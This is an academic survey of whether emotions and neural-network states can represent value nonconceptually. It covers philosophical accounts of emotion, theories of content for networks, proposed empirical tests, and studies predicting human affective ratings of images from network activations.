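Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-emotional value awareness and the content-priority view*, asks what kind of awareness of value could come before emotion. If it is a judgement, infants and many animals could not have emotions. Nor could a woman who has spent her life in a bare grey room feel awe at her first sight of the Grand Canyon, because she would lack the concept *awesome*. Perception does not seem to fit either, because when a car swerves towards a pedestrian, she does not seem to perceive the danger calmly and then become terrified.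 Some philosophers propose a special feeling of value that is not an emotion. In reply, Mitchell imagines someone telling a friend that the *Mona Lisa* struck him as beautiful but did not move him, and thinks the friend could make no sense of this. Many people would understand the remark, though Mitchell could say that they take it to report an intellectual verdict.

Müller replies that the terror may follow the perception too quickly for the pedestrian to notice which came first. Afterwards, the pedestrian can imagine the car slower or further away and see which changes affect her fear. She may find that she was responding to a threat. This test can help show what the fear was about, but it can't show whether the perception came before the terror, since the result would be the same if the terror itself had presented the threat. Mitchell favours such an account, on which the emotion responds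 to the car's speed and closeness and in doing so represents its danger.

Müller's argument is more persuasive about what makes an emotion intelligible than about what happens first in someone's mind. Even if he is right that people register value before they feel an emotion, they might still perceive that value without evaluative concepts, for example by seeing a dog as dangerous just before they feel afraid.

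### Do emotions represent value at all?

Dokic and Lemaire, in *Are emotions perceptions of value?*, argue that emotions do not present values as such, and that any value they appear to present comes from outside the emotion. Suppose a person sees a dog, recognises it as dangerous, and feels afraid. On their account, she recognises the danger through her ability to categorise what she sees, and mistakes the result for part of her fear. Yip replies that most perception involves further processing. For example, the visual system works out depth from texture and the input of both eyes, and we still say that people see depth. This is a fair defence of the perceptual theory, but it does not help nonconceptualism if the added step applies a concept. Lemaire (2018) therefore asks Tappolet to explain how an emotional experience could represent a value nonconceptually.

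Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni instead treat fear as an attitude, a way of relating to the dog, just as belief and doubt are different ways of relating to the same proposition. On their view, fear is correct only if the dog is dangerous, but it does not represent the dog as dangerous. Milona (2021) defends the perceptual theory against this view.

Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones argue more generally, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, that we should say a state represents something only if we need to in order to explain what happens. Certain bacteria contain magnetic structures that line up with the earth's field and so steer them down towards the oxygen-poor water they need. A mechanical account explains this completely, so there is no reason to add that the bacteria represent safety. Salivation is a fitting response when there is food and an unfitting one when there isn't, yet it does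 not represent food. So the fact that fear can fit or fail to fit a situation does not show that fear represents danger.

Following Tyler Burge, Schroeter and colleagues argue that vision does better on this test. The visual system derives stable properties, such as shape, from the changing pattern of light that reaches the eye. A tilted plate, for example, looks round even though it casts an oval image on the retina. Schroeter and colleagues doubt that emotional systems construct anything comparable for value. They also ask why, if emotions do represent something, it should be value. A frog keeps snapping at any small, dark, moving object, even an inedible pellet, so they conclude that its visual state represents something small, dark and moving, not food. By the same reasoning, if an animal is frightened by any large shape that suddenly looms up, its fear might represent only the looming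 shape.

They argue that nobody has yet adequately supported the view that emotions represent value, but they do not claim to have refuted it. Their demand for that support seems reasonable, since otherwise any useful reflex could count as a perception of value.

### What makes a feeling about value?

If emotions represent value, something should explain why they do, and why fear represents danger rather than, say, beauty. A theory of how mental states get their content is called a psychosemantics. Ballard (2024), in *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value*, argues that defenders of the perceptual theory need a psychosemantics for emotions, and that only Jesse Prinz has tried to provide one.

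On Prinz's account, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with and has the function of detecting, a function it gets from evolution or learning. Each emotion registers a distinctive pattern of bodily changes and through them detects a matter of concern, such as danger or loss. Prinz compares emotions to a driver's radar detector. The beep represents police radar without resembling it, because radar sets off the beep and the device was built to detect radar.

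Ballard objects that this makes the connection between feeling and value arbitrary. Any sound could have stood for radar, but revulsion seems naturally suited to foul things. One could reply that revulsion suits foul things because it makes people recoil from them, as they should. In response, Ballard imagines a creature that feels what we would call revulsion when it looks at a mountain landscape. The feeling represents the landscape as beautiful and leads the creature to linger and take photographs. Ballard thinks the feeling would still be deeply out of place, even though everything the creature does suits a beautiful view.

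This objection depends on an intuition that Prinz could reject, since many representations, including the word "danger", are arbitrarily connected to what they represent. Ballard also allows that Prinz's theory may need only modification. The objection does not obviously apply to a state that does not feel like anything. But one could still ask the question behind it, which is what makes such a state about danger rather than the sights and sounds that usually accompany it.

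### Tracking, representing and being moved

Several of these disagreements become clearer if we distinguish between tracking value, representing it, and being moved by it. A state *tracks* value if it varies reliably with features that tend to accompany value. A state *represents* something as good or bad if the state is inaccurate when the thing is not good or bad in that way. Someone is *moved* by value if her response to it changes what she does or is inclined to do. In the fuller sense that applies to people, she must also feel something.

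Tracking value, representing it and being motivated by it do not always occur together. Magnetic structures in some bacteria track safe water and steer the bacteria, but if Schroeter and colleagues are right, the structures represent nothing. A toxicologist can judge that a sealed vial would be lethal without feeling any urge to back away. A network whose internal states predict how people will feel about a photograph must be tracking something that moves people, but it may not represent the photograph as pleasant, and it need not have any motivation to approach the scene.

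The pattern inside the kitchen robot tracks danger as long as most of the knives the robot encounters are real. But if the pattern responds just as strongly to a rubber knife and not at all to hot oil, the simplest explanation is that it represents a blade near a hand. There would be much stronger evidence that it represents danger if it responded to hazards that look nothing alike and not to harmless things that look like hazards. That would be the sort of constancy Burge finds in vision.

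Even this might show only that the pattern represents an injury as likely, which is different from representing it as bad. On Tappolet's account, the difference lies partly in finding certain responses called for. If she is right, being moved may be part of what it takes to represent value without concepts, at least for a creature that cannot think that injuries are bad. But the arm slowing down would not be enough to show this, since the bacterium also changes course.

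### Moral properties

Philosophers have defended nonconceptual perception of moral properties, but much less fully than that of danger and disgust. According to Schroeter and colleagues, many theorists hold that indignation represents a situation as unjust in the same nonconceptual way that fear represents danger. Tappolet thinks her account plausibly extends to indignation and pride, but she leaves the question open because many people take these emotions to involve normative judgements. Mitchell gives an example close to morality, in which a child feels uneasy at an adult's devious smile before she has any concept of insincerity. But here too, the child may be picking up only that something is wrong with the smile.

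The best-known defence of moral perception from outside the theory of emotion is Robert Audi's 2013 book *Moral Perception*, which holds that people can perceive wrongs and injustices. This does not settle whether they need moral concepts to do so. A child who sees one man cheat another sees something wrong, but may not see *that* it is wrong.

In *Evaluative Perception as Response Dependent Representation* (2018), a chapter in a collection edited by Anna Bergqvist and Robert Cowan, Paul Noordhof argues that perceptual experience includes more than sensory properties. People who sort chicks by sex can see which are male without being aware of the precise cues they use. But he thinks this is arguably not enough to show that people perceive value, because representing an evaluative property also requires responding in certain ways. He works this out for pain but only outlines it for moral properties.

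Wrongness is a harder case than danger because much of what makes an act wrong can lie outside the scene. A child who takes a toy from another child may be stealing it or getting her own toy back, and the two events can look alike. A feeling that responded only to the snatching would track one common sign of wrongdoing. To represent the act as wrong, the feeling would also have to depend on who owned the toy, which an observer usually has to remember or be told.

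## Can a neural network have nonconceptual content, and how could one tell?

Philosophers can usually assume that a person's perceptual experience is about the world, but they need an argument to say the same of a network's internal states. Some numbers inside the kitchen robot rise when a knife nears a child's hand, but that correlation alone doesn't make them represent danger. The processor's temperature also rises when it works harder, and nobody thinks the temperature represents the workload. So before asking whether the robot represents danger with or without concepts, we need to explain what makes its states represent anything.

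### When a network's states are about the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) begins with a puzzle that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about computers that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no language and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese can look up string after string without learning what any of them refers to. Neural networks seem to have the same problem, because they relate vectors only to other vectors.

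Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system uses it for that reason. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because carrying the information helped. This history makes error possible. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, cells in the visual cortex respond to edges that are not there, and this counts as a mistake only because evolution selected those cells to detect edges.

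They regard training as selection of this kind. If developers train a language model to prefer factually accurate answers, the training favours internal states that track facts. They suggest, more tentatively, that learning to predict text is sometimes enough. A network trained only on move records from the board game Othello came to encode which squares each player held. When researchers changed this encoding, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

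On this account, a camera or a robotic body does not by itself make a model's states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider CLIP a doubtful case, because its training rewards it only for matching pictures with captions. In the 2022 system SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out. The language model gains no new content from the robot, because nobody retrained it on whether the actions succeeded. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are better candidates. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, the two philosophers single out Google's Gemini Robotics and the π series, which includes π0.5. Training stabilises at least some of these models' internal states because those states help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result.

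This supports treating the kitchen robot's pattern as a representation if training kept it because slowing down near hands led to better results. But many VLAs learn mainly by copying recorded demonstrations. Such training rewards movements that resemble the demonstrator's, whether or not anyone would have been hurt, so the doubt about CLIP applies here too. One could reply that the demonstrators slowed down because of the child, and that the easiest way to match them is to track what they were responding to. But a similar reply would defend CLIP, since the easiest way to match a photograph with its caption is often to track what was in front of the camera. The difference between CLIP and the Othello network may therefore be smaller than Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest.

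Their account also implies that experiments on activations cannot settle the matter alone. They imagine an untrained model that has, by coincidence, exactly the same parameters as a trained one. It would give the same answers, but they hold that its states would represent nothing until further training gave them functions. So anyone who says that a state represents danger needs to know how the model learned as well as what the state does now.

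Content might also be based on structure. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, examines what it would take for language models to represent the world through internal states whose relations to one another mirror relations among things. By this standard, the robot might represent distances if its states for blades two and three centimetres away were more alike than its states for blades two and thirty centimetres away.

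### Why a network's content might be nonconceptual

If networks do have content, an old argument gives reason to expect much of it to be nonconceptual. In *The connectionist construction of concepts*, Cussins (1990) argued that classical cognitive science explains the mind through relations among concepts, and between concepts and the parts of a system that sense or act, and that this doesn't suit connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed to describe the nonconceptual content of experience in terms of what a creature can do. The creature perceives its surroundings as a set of possibilities for action, and its states succeed or fail rather than being true or false, as thoughts are. On this proposal, the robot's pattern might present the knife as something to slow down for. This content is weaker than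 the kind that makes a state accurate or inaccurate, because slowing down can be right even if the robot has the scene wrong.

*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2021) describes more exactly how processing in a network can differ from reasoning with concepts. Shea calls a step content-specific if it tends to give correct results only because of the particular contents involved. For example, learning which images to label "train" doesn't help a network decide which to label "cherry". The inference from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is not content-specific, because the same procedure works for robins or anything else.

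Shea thinks human concepts are so useful because they take part in both kinds of processing. A person sees certain shapes and textures and thinks *that's a cat*, which is a content-specific step, and can then use the same concept in an inference about all cats. Perception also sorts things into categories, but Shea says this alone does not produce elements that thought can recombine. If the robot's pattern only ever slows the arm, we have no reason to credit the robot with a concept of danger. We would have more reason if the robot applied a general rule, such as putting anything dangerous out of a child's reach, in the same way to knives and bleach.

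Content-specific processing can still be conceptual, though. Someone may be disposed to move straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks", which is a content-specific step that uses concepts. Networks are also not limited to content-specific steps. Shea cites evidence that parts of some language models perform fairly general operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence. His distinction is therefore most useful for comparing states within a network.

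### Reasons for doubt

Gunther (2001), in *Content, illusion, partition*, holds that a state with nonconceptual content must be mental and must represent something for a subject. He is right that lacking concepts is not enough, since refrigerators and messy rooms lack them too, and this does not give their states nonconceptual content. His condition also excludes the robot unless the robot has mental states.

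Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind. Cells in the visual cortex represent edges but understand nothing about them. However, those cells belong to an animal, which is a subject, and a robot may not be one. Someone who accepts Gunther's condition and doubts that robots have minds can still ask whether a robot's states serve the same function as nonconceptual representations in animals, which experiments can address.

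A reader of the Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak, raised the opposite worry, that the vector grounding account attributes content to too many systems. Engineers tune simple feedback controllers until they work well, so a controller's states also seem to be selected for guiding successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller has very simple content. Or they could adopt the stricter rule that Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones apply to emotions, and ascribe content only where it is needed to explain what happens.

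Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023), in *Rejecting Cognitivism*, aim to explain deep learning without appealing to internal representations of external things. Engineers often call a layer's activations a representation because the same activations can be reused for another task. Beckmann and colleagues reply that this makes the activations a representation *for the engineer*. The activations correspond to one particular picture rather than a general property, and nobody can recover that picture perfectly from them.

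They compare a trained network to a habit, using an example from the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A blind man used to his cane perceives objects with its tip, without having to work out their shape from the pressure on his palm. Past experience has changed how he perceives without leaving a separate record of each episode, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

They mainly argue against the idea that networks contain symbols that each stand for one thing, like the marks on the tape of a Turing machine. Nonconceptual content does not require such symbols, so its defenders can accept the comparison with habit. But the distinction between what an engineer can learn from activations and what the activations do for the network matters here, because an engineer's probe may find information that the network never uses.

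Peacocke's early view that nonconceptual content requires some concepts would also have excluded many networks. He later withdrew it, but his requirements for representing an objective space are still demanding. They include maintaining an integrated layout of one's surroundings and recognising places one has encountered before. An image-only network that processes each photograph separately does neither, so by this standard it might represent how a scene looks from the camera without representing where things are in the world. The kitchen robot has a better chance because it can receive readings of its own posture and its view changes as it moves, but it would still have to combine this information into a layout.

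### Six tests

Whether a state is nonconceptual also depends on what having a concept requires. The philosopher Paul Churchland's position is close to the minimal view, on which anything that can tell dangerous things from other things has the concept of danger. Matthew Brown explains in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now*, on the Blog of the APA, that Churchland identifies concepts with dense regions in the space of a network's possible activations. A network that sorts faces by sex would have one region for male faces and another for female ones, with ambiguous faces near the border. By this standard, the robot would have a concept of danger as soon as its activations for dangerous scenes formed their own cluster, and few trained networks would have any nonconceptual states of interest.

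The six tests below rely on a stronger notion of a concept, as something that is used in inference and combines freely with other concepts. The tests were devised for this reference, and someone with a different notion of a concept would choose different ones.

| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Readout | A probe can read the property off the activations in new cases, after controls for visual confounds |
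| Use | The system's own behaviour depends on the state |
| Grain | The state varies more finely than the system's own categories |
| Limited recombination | The state does not combine freely with other states |
| Independence from words | The state can occur where the matching word or category is absent or disabled |
| Value | The state tracks value, and not merely something that accompanies it |

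The tests follow from the definition. A representation carries information that the system uses, so researchers test whether they can read the information out and whether the system uses it. The representation is nonconceptual if a system could have it without the matching concepts. Researchers cannot observe this directly, so they look for signs of it in the representation's grain, limited recombination and independence from words. They then use the value test to check whether the state represents danger or only knives.

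For the readout test, researchers might train a linear probe to predict people's ratings of how dangerous various kitchen scenes are, then test it on new kitchens with new knives. Dangerous scenes may also contain more shiny metal or larger hands, so the researchers should check how well brightness, contrast and object size alone predict the ratings. Matched scenes would also help, such as the same knife at the same distance from the same hand, moving towards it in one clip and away from it in the other. Even then, a pass could be misleading. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's content may be partly or wholly "alien", matching no human concept. The robot might track some mixture of closeness, speed and shine that has no name, and a probe for danger would then succeed only because danger overlaps with this mixture.

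The use test is whether the robot uses the information. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report a criterion from recent philosophical work that a feature represents something only if it helps cause the relevant behaviour in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. Besides removing the robot's pattern, researchers could set it to the level it normally has when the knife is five centimetres further away. If the arm then moved at its normal speed for that distance, and this held across many distances, the pattern would very probably be setting the arm's speed. But a pattern that meant only "move slowly" could also pass. The test is also hard to apply to image-only networks, which produce vectors and do not act. Researchers can check whether later layers use the state, but if they train an extra component to use it, the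 result may not show that the network itself does.

The grain test comes from the argument about shades of colour. Suppose the robot's language model sorts scenes into "safe", "risky" and "dangerous". Three scenes all count as dangerous, but the pattern stands at 6, 7 and 8, and the arm slows to 9, 6 and 3 centimetres per second. The three categories cannot explain these differences. But the pattern might reflect how confident the network is that the scene is dangerous, rather than how dangerous the scene is. Researchers could separate the two by blurring the picture, which should lower confidence without changing how dangerous the knife is. They also have to find the finest distinctions the system can make in its judgements, since a model that can rate danger out of 100 has far more than three categories. Even then, a conceptualist could say that the system has a fleeting concept of *that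 dangerous*.

A fine grain suggests an analogue format. Corey Maley's *Structural and Analog Representation* argues that structural and analogue representation are the same kind of representation. If so, researchers could also look for an analogue format by checking whether relations among the robot's states mirror relations among degrees of danger.

The test of limited recombination is based on Evans's generality constraint. Researchers would first confirm that the robot can detect both pans and heat, and then see whether the pattern that arises for knives also arises for a hot pan. They could also check whether the robot can use that pattern when planning around a knife that is out of sight in a drawer. A failure might mean only that the training data contained no hot pans, or that the image was too noisy. A regular pattern of failures, of the kind Beck predicts for analogue states, would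 be more informative. If the robot could rank blades at very different distances, but never blades at 2 and 3 centimetres, however clear the picture, the format of the representation would be a likely cause. A reflex also fails to recombine, so limited recombination is evidence of nonconceptual content only if there is separate evidence that the state has content.

To test whether the pattern depends on words, researchers can study networks that never learned from language, or disable the word "danger" in a model that did. If the pattern still arises and the robot's arm still slows, the pattern probably does not depend on the word. But a model without the word "danger" might still have the concept under "hazard" or "risk", and a network that has never processed a word might have concepts of some other kind.

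Even if disabling the word changes a state, the state may still be nonconceptual. On Macpherson's view, knowledge of bananas can change the colour a person sees without making her experience conceptual. Similarly, the word "danger" might help produce the robot's state without being part of it.

The value test needs scenes in which danger varies independently of its usual signs. Researchers could show the robot hazards that look nothing alike, such as a knife and hot oil, and also the same knife near a bare hand and near a hand in a cut-proof glove. A rubber knife is a fair test only if the camera can pick up a clue, such as the blade bending a moment earlier, because a perfect copy would fool anyone. A pattern that followed the danger through all these changes would be tracking more than the presence of a knife.

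This still would not settle whether the pattern represents an injury as likely or as bad. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider traditional worries about a state's exact content misguided once theories of content become part of scientific explanation. But the difference matters here, because only representing the injury as bad is evaluative. Beauty and disgust raise a further difficulty. Researchers can test a representation of danger against actual injuries, but they can usually test a representation of beauty only against what people find beautiful. A network that passes this second test might represent beauty or merely predict people's reactions.

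### Is a direction that can be added anywhere a concept?

Many of the features researchers find are directions, and researchers can add a direction for danger to the activations for a knife, a pan or a cat. This looks like the free recombination Evans had in mind. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one such feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet, is a functional analogue of a concept because it unifies many different inputs and has a causal role. It responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and responds most strongly only when the bridge is present. When researchers amplified it, the model brought unrelated conversations back to the bridge.

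This is good evidence that the feature is general. Researchers can also add it to other activations, but this shows very little, because any two vectors of the same dimension can be added. They could add a direction for image brightness in the same way without giving the network a concept of brightness.

Adding vectors can also lose the information about which object has which property, which Evans's constraint depends on. Let *k* and *p* be the vectors for the knife and the pan, and *d* and *c* the directions for dangerous and clean. If a model stored a whole scene as a single sum, "the knife is dangerous and the pan is clean" would be *k + d + p + c*. "The pan is dangerous and the knife is clean" would be *p + d + k + c*, which is the same vector. That vector would include all four components, but the model could not use it to distinguish the two thoughts.

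Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they keep a separate vector for each patch of the picture. They could store *k + d* where the knife is and *p + c* where the pan is. Researchers could therefore swap *d* and *c* between the two places and observe what the robot does. If it began to keep the child away from the pan and handled the knife freely, its later layers would be using the directions much as a thinker uses concepts. If it only slowed down, *d* might just be a signal that slows the robot in general.

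The robot would also have to form such combinations without help from researchers, and use them in inference. As Shea points out, a network can have representations with recombinable parts and still process them in content-specific ways. So a direction corresponding to danger is only slight evidence of a concept. It is not evidence against an analogue representation, since a network's activations can lie any distance along a direction.

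### Models that have the word "danger"

A VLM can use the word "danger" in a sentence and may have the concept too, but some of its states about danger could still be nonconceptual. Under the definition, a state is nonconceptual if a system could be in it without having the concept, even if the system does have it. A vision scientist knows what a zero-crossing is, but the early stages of her vision would register zero-crossings in the same way if she had never heard of them.

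In most VLMs, the vision encoder processes an image before the language model receives any of its output. Researchers could detach the language model, or replace it with one that had never learned the word "danger", without changing the encoder's activations for a given photograph. Those activations therefore do not depend on the language model having a concept of danger. Captions may have shaped the encoder during training, as they did in CLIP, but a state can result from training on people's words without being made up of concepts.

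Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of a complex AI system has the content: the base model, a planning module, or the whole loop that uses tools and acts. In a VLM, one could attribute the representation of danger to the encoder, which has no word for it, or to the whole model, which has one. Either way, the activations would be independent of the language model's concept. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a single network may contain several formats of representation. This fits a model that has both a graded, picture-like state and a reusable concept.

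States inside the language model are harder to classify, because vectors from the picture and from words influence one another at every layer. A state that tracks danger in a middle layer could be a copy of what the encoder passed on, an application of the concept of danger to the picture, or a mixture of the two. If the state disappeared when researchers disabled the word "danger", they would still have to find out whether the concept had been part of the state or had only helped produce it.

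## Do networks trained only on images encode how people feel about what they see?

A network trained only on images has no words for danger or beauty, so a state inside it that tracked how good or bad things are would be a strong candidate for a nonconceptual representation of value. Such networks are also used in larger systems, as DINOv2 is in OpenVLA. Most of the evidence concerns people's ratings of photographs for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are), arousal (how calming or stirring they are) and beauty.

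### Predicting ratings from activations

In *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) tested 180 networks and classed 160 of them as purely perceptual, although many of those had learned to sort photographs by object label. The main image set, OASIS, has 900 photographs of people, animals, objects and scenes, with all three kinds of rating from more than 1,500 people. A second set has 562 images of art, faces, landscapes and buildings, rated only for beauty.

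The researchers recorded each layer's activations for every image. They then fitted a linear regression to all the images but one, used it to predict the average human rating of the remaining image, and repeated this for every image. A layer's score is the correlation *r* between the predicted and actual ratings.

Even a perfect method could not reach a correlation of 1, because average ratings contain some noise. To measure the noise, the researchers repeatedly split the raters into two random halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. They call the result, after a standard correction for the smaller groups, the split-half reliability, *s* below. The share of explainable variance that a network accounts for is then

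*r*² / *s*²

The table shows the averages for 72 object-recognition networks, using the best layer of each. For valence, the average correlation was 0.663 and the reliability was 0.992. Dividing the square of the first by the square of the second gives 0.440 / 0.984, or about 0.45.

| Rating | Correlation (*r*) | Reliability (*s*) | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, OASIS | 0.688 | 0.963 | 0.51 |
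| Valence, OASIS | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.45 |
| Beauty, OASIS | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| Beauty, second set | 0.671 | 0.862 | 0.61 |

The best of the 160 networks, a ConvNeXt model trained to label objects in 14 million images, accounted for 72.9% of the explainable variance, averaged over the four sets of ratings. So a weighted sum of its activations predicts most of what people share in their reactions to these pictures.

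The networks did worst at predicting valence, the rating closest in meaning to good and bad. For arousal, the average network's predictions were closer to the group's average than 78 per cent of individual raters were. The figure was 74 per cent for beauty, but only 17 per cent for valence.

The results also concern shared taste more than any one person's feelings. When the researchers fitted regressions to individuals, the average correlation for beauty fell to 0.43, with individual correlations ranging from −0.08 to 0.67. People with typical tastes were easier to predict. Vision-language models have a similar limitation. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki (2026) asked 16 of them directly for ratings, and the best correlated with human averages at above 0.75. But in *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), none of 17 models reliably matched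 how valence ratings of particular images differ with people's age.

### What training contributes

Conwell and colleagues compared the 72 networks with untrained copies, whose weights were random, to check whether these predictions depended on simple properties of the pictures, such as brightness, that any large network would preserve. No untrained copy did better than its trained counterpart on any rating. For OASIS, the layers that predicted ratings best were on average 93 to 96 per cent of the way through the network. The correlation rose by an average of 0.42 from the first layer to the last.

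How well a network predicts the ratings also depends on the task it was trained for. The researchers compared 24 networks with the same design, trained on the same 4.5 million images, mostly of indoor scenes, but for different tasks, such as finding edges or estimating depth. The two trained to classify objects and scenes predicted every rating best. Both did worse than networks of the same design trained on more varied images.

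A network does not seem to need human categories for its activations to predict human feelings. Twenty-two of the networks had learned from the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without seeing the labels. Many networks of this kind learn to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph, such as different crops, and different vectors to different photographs. The 22 networks had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.688, against 0.685 for networks that had learned the labels. The best label-free network, which had learned from a billion images, explained 68.8% of the explainable variance and did not differ significantly from the ConvNeXt model.

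Conwell and colleagues conclude that a network doesn't need to be explicitly taught categories for researchers to predict people's feelings from it. They also caution that training without labels may produce categories implicitly. For example, pictures of spiders may have similar vectors because they look alike. Many of the features that let researchers predict feelings from label-free networks may also let them predict what is in the picture.

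### How much language adds

A version of CLIP scored highest in the survey. Its image encoder, which was trained with captions, explained 87% of the explainable variance. But OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions, hundreds of times as many images as in ImageNet's usual training set. Some captions probably also express feelings directly, as in "a picture of a beautiful sunset".

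The nine SLIP networks allow a fairer comparison because they all learned from the same 15 million images. They come in three sizes, and at each size one network learned from images alone, one from matching images with captions, and one from both tasks. Caption matching alone accounted for 0.041 more of the explainable variance than image-only training in the smallest size and 0.046 more in the largest, with no reliable difference in the middle size. Training on both tasks did better than either task alone at every size, and in the largest it accounted for 0.121 more than caption matching alone. OpenAI's CLIP was still well ahead of the best SLIP network of the same size, so CLIP's training images probably mattered as well as the captions.

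In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) found much the same for beauty alone. Adding captions to image training raised the explained share by 0.067, while replacing image training with captions made no reliable difference. Language therefore helps, but most of the information about people's average reactions is available without it.

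### Removing the units that respond to unpleasant pictures

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, read the activations of VGG-16, an older object-recognition network, and also removed parts of it. They used human ratings to sort two sets of photographs, IAPS and NAPS, into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant, and converted them to greyscale so that colour could not explain the results.

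The researchers treated each of the network's filters as a unit and measured which of three categories of picture it responded to most. Every unit favours one category at least slightly, so a preference alone is unremarkable. The researchers dropped the fifth of units with the weakest preferences and, from the rest, kept those that favoured the same category in both picture sets. More units passed than would be expected by chance, and selectivity was stronger in deeper layers. An untrained copy of the network had fewer such units from the fifth layer onwards.

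VGG-16's last layer identifies objects, with one unit for each of 1,000 kinds. To test whether the selective units mattered for emotion, the researchers replaced this layer with a two-unit layer. They trained only the connections to the new layer, to separate, for example, unpleasant pictures from all others. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the network finds most of the unpleasant pictures and raises few false alarms.

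Setting the output of the selective units to zero lowered the F1 score for unpleasant pictures from 0.62 to 0.13 on IAPS and from 0.67 to 0.41 on NAPS. For pleasant pictures, the score fell from 0.70 on both sets to 0.56 on IAPS and 0.49 on NAPS. These are the largest drops the researchers found in any layer. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference, and amplifying the selective units raised the IAPS score for unpleasant pictures to 0.69.

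But the researchers added the emotion readout after the network had been trained, so the lesions show which units the readout relies on, not what VGG-16 itself does with them. The fall in F1 score to 0.13 may also overstate how much information was lost. The readout had learned to treat activity in certain units as a sign of unpleasantness, so it may have stopped classifying pictures as unpleasant once those units were disabled. That would reduce the F1 score to zero even if other units still carried the information. Training a new readout after the lesion would show how much information was left.

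Researchers could test what the units do in VGG-16 by restoring the original layer, removing the units, and checking which objects the network can no longer identify. If these were mostly snakes and guns, the units would probably help the network recognise them.

In a later paper, *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the same group (Leem, Keil and colleagues, 2026) kept VGG-16 fixed and attached a separate module trained on people's valence ratings. They then repeatedly showed the combined system a striped patch at one angle next to unpleasant photographs, and a patch at another angle next to pleasant ones. The patches alone then affected the predicted valence, much as a neutral signal can frighten a person after being paired with electric shocks. Here too, everything the system learned about valence was in the parts the researchers had added.

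### Feelings, or the things people have feelings about?

The main deflationary reading of these results is that the networks encode snakes, wounds and landscapes, and that people's feelings follow those. Suppose a network has one feature for snakes, one for wounds and one for sunsets, each with the value 1 when the thing is in the picture and 0 when it is not. It has nothing for pleasantness. A regression on ratings from 1 to 7 could still arrive at this formula:

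rating = 4 − 2 × snake − 3 × wound + 2 × sunset

It would correctly predict 2 for a snake, 1 for a wound and 6 for a sunset. But the network would supply only the information about what is in the picture. The information that snakes are unpleasant would be in the weight of −2, which came from the human ratings.

Several findings fit this reading. Object and scene classification were the most useful tasks, and the deepest layers, which carry the most information about what a picture shows, gave the best predictions. Liu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by also sorting their photographs by object. They found that the units responded more strongly to differences in emotion than in object, but they call this analysis preliminary because many object categories contained few pictures.

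The networks probably encode more than broad categories. Conwell and colleagues' average correlation for beauty was 0.884 among faces alone, so the activations must distinguish faces that people find more beautiful from those they find less so. Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, also partly replicated the main result with 1,544 new photographs of rooms, streets and other built spaces, none containing people or text. They predicted 78 per cent of the variance in average valence ratings from a vision transformer trained to classify photographs, without correcting for noise. The figure for CLIP was 87 per cent.

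Short captions also leave out much of what the networks encode. In their 2024 study, Conwell and colleagues had models caption the OASIS photographs, then predicted beauty ratings from the text alone. Counting the words in the captions accounted for 19 per cent of the explainable variance. The best combination of captioning and language model reached 60 per cent, while CLIP's image features reached 83 per cent. But better captions and language models had raised the text score from 39 to 60 per cent, so fuller descriptions might close more of the gap.

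Some feelings may not depend on recognising anything. *The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* describes a model that predicts valence from colour and composition without identifying objects. Its predictions were better for abstract paintings than for photographs. They also matched people's feelings about photographs more closely when people saw the photographs upside down for a tenth of a second, which made the contents hard to recognise. But in *Contour features predict valence and threat judgements in scenes*, the shapes of outlines, another simple property, explained only a small share of the differences in how pleasant people found photographs.

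None of this rules out a broader version of the deflationary reading. Smooth skin, peeling paint and warm light are not object categories, but they are still descriptive features that a regression can weight by how people feel about them. However, it would be unfair to require a network to detect value without such features, because people need them too. A person sees that a cliff edge is dangerous by seeing the drop. The important question is whether the network itself represents the cliff edge, the snake and the wound as alike because all three are bad for people, or whether only the regression groups them.

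Yonekura and colleagues report one result that does not depend on fitting a regression to the ratings. For each photograph, they averaged the valence ratings of the five photographs with the closest vectors. These averages correlated with the photographs' own ratings at 0.88 for the vision transformer. So pictures that people feel similarly about tend to lie near one another in the network. But visual similarity could explain this, since two derelict rooms, for example, also look alike. To show that the network groups things by value, researchers would have to find pictures, such as a derelict room and a wound, that lie closer together than their visual similarity can explain.

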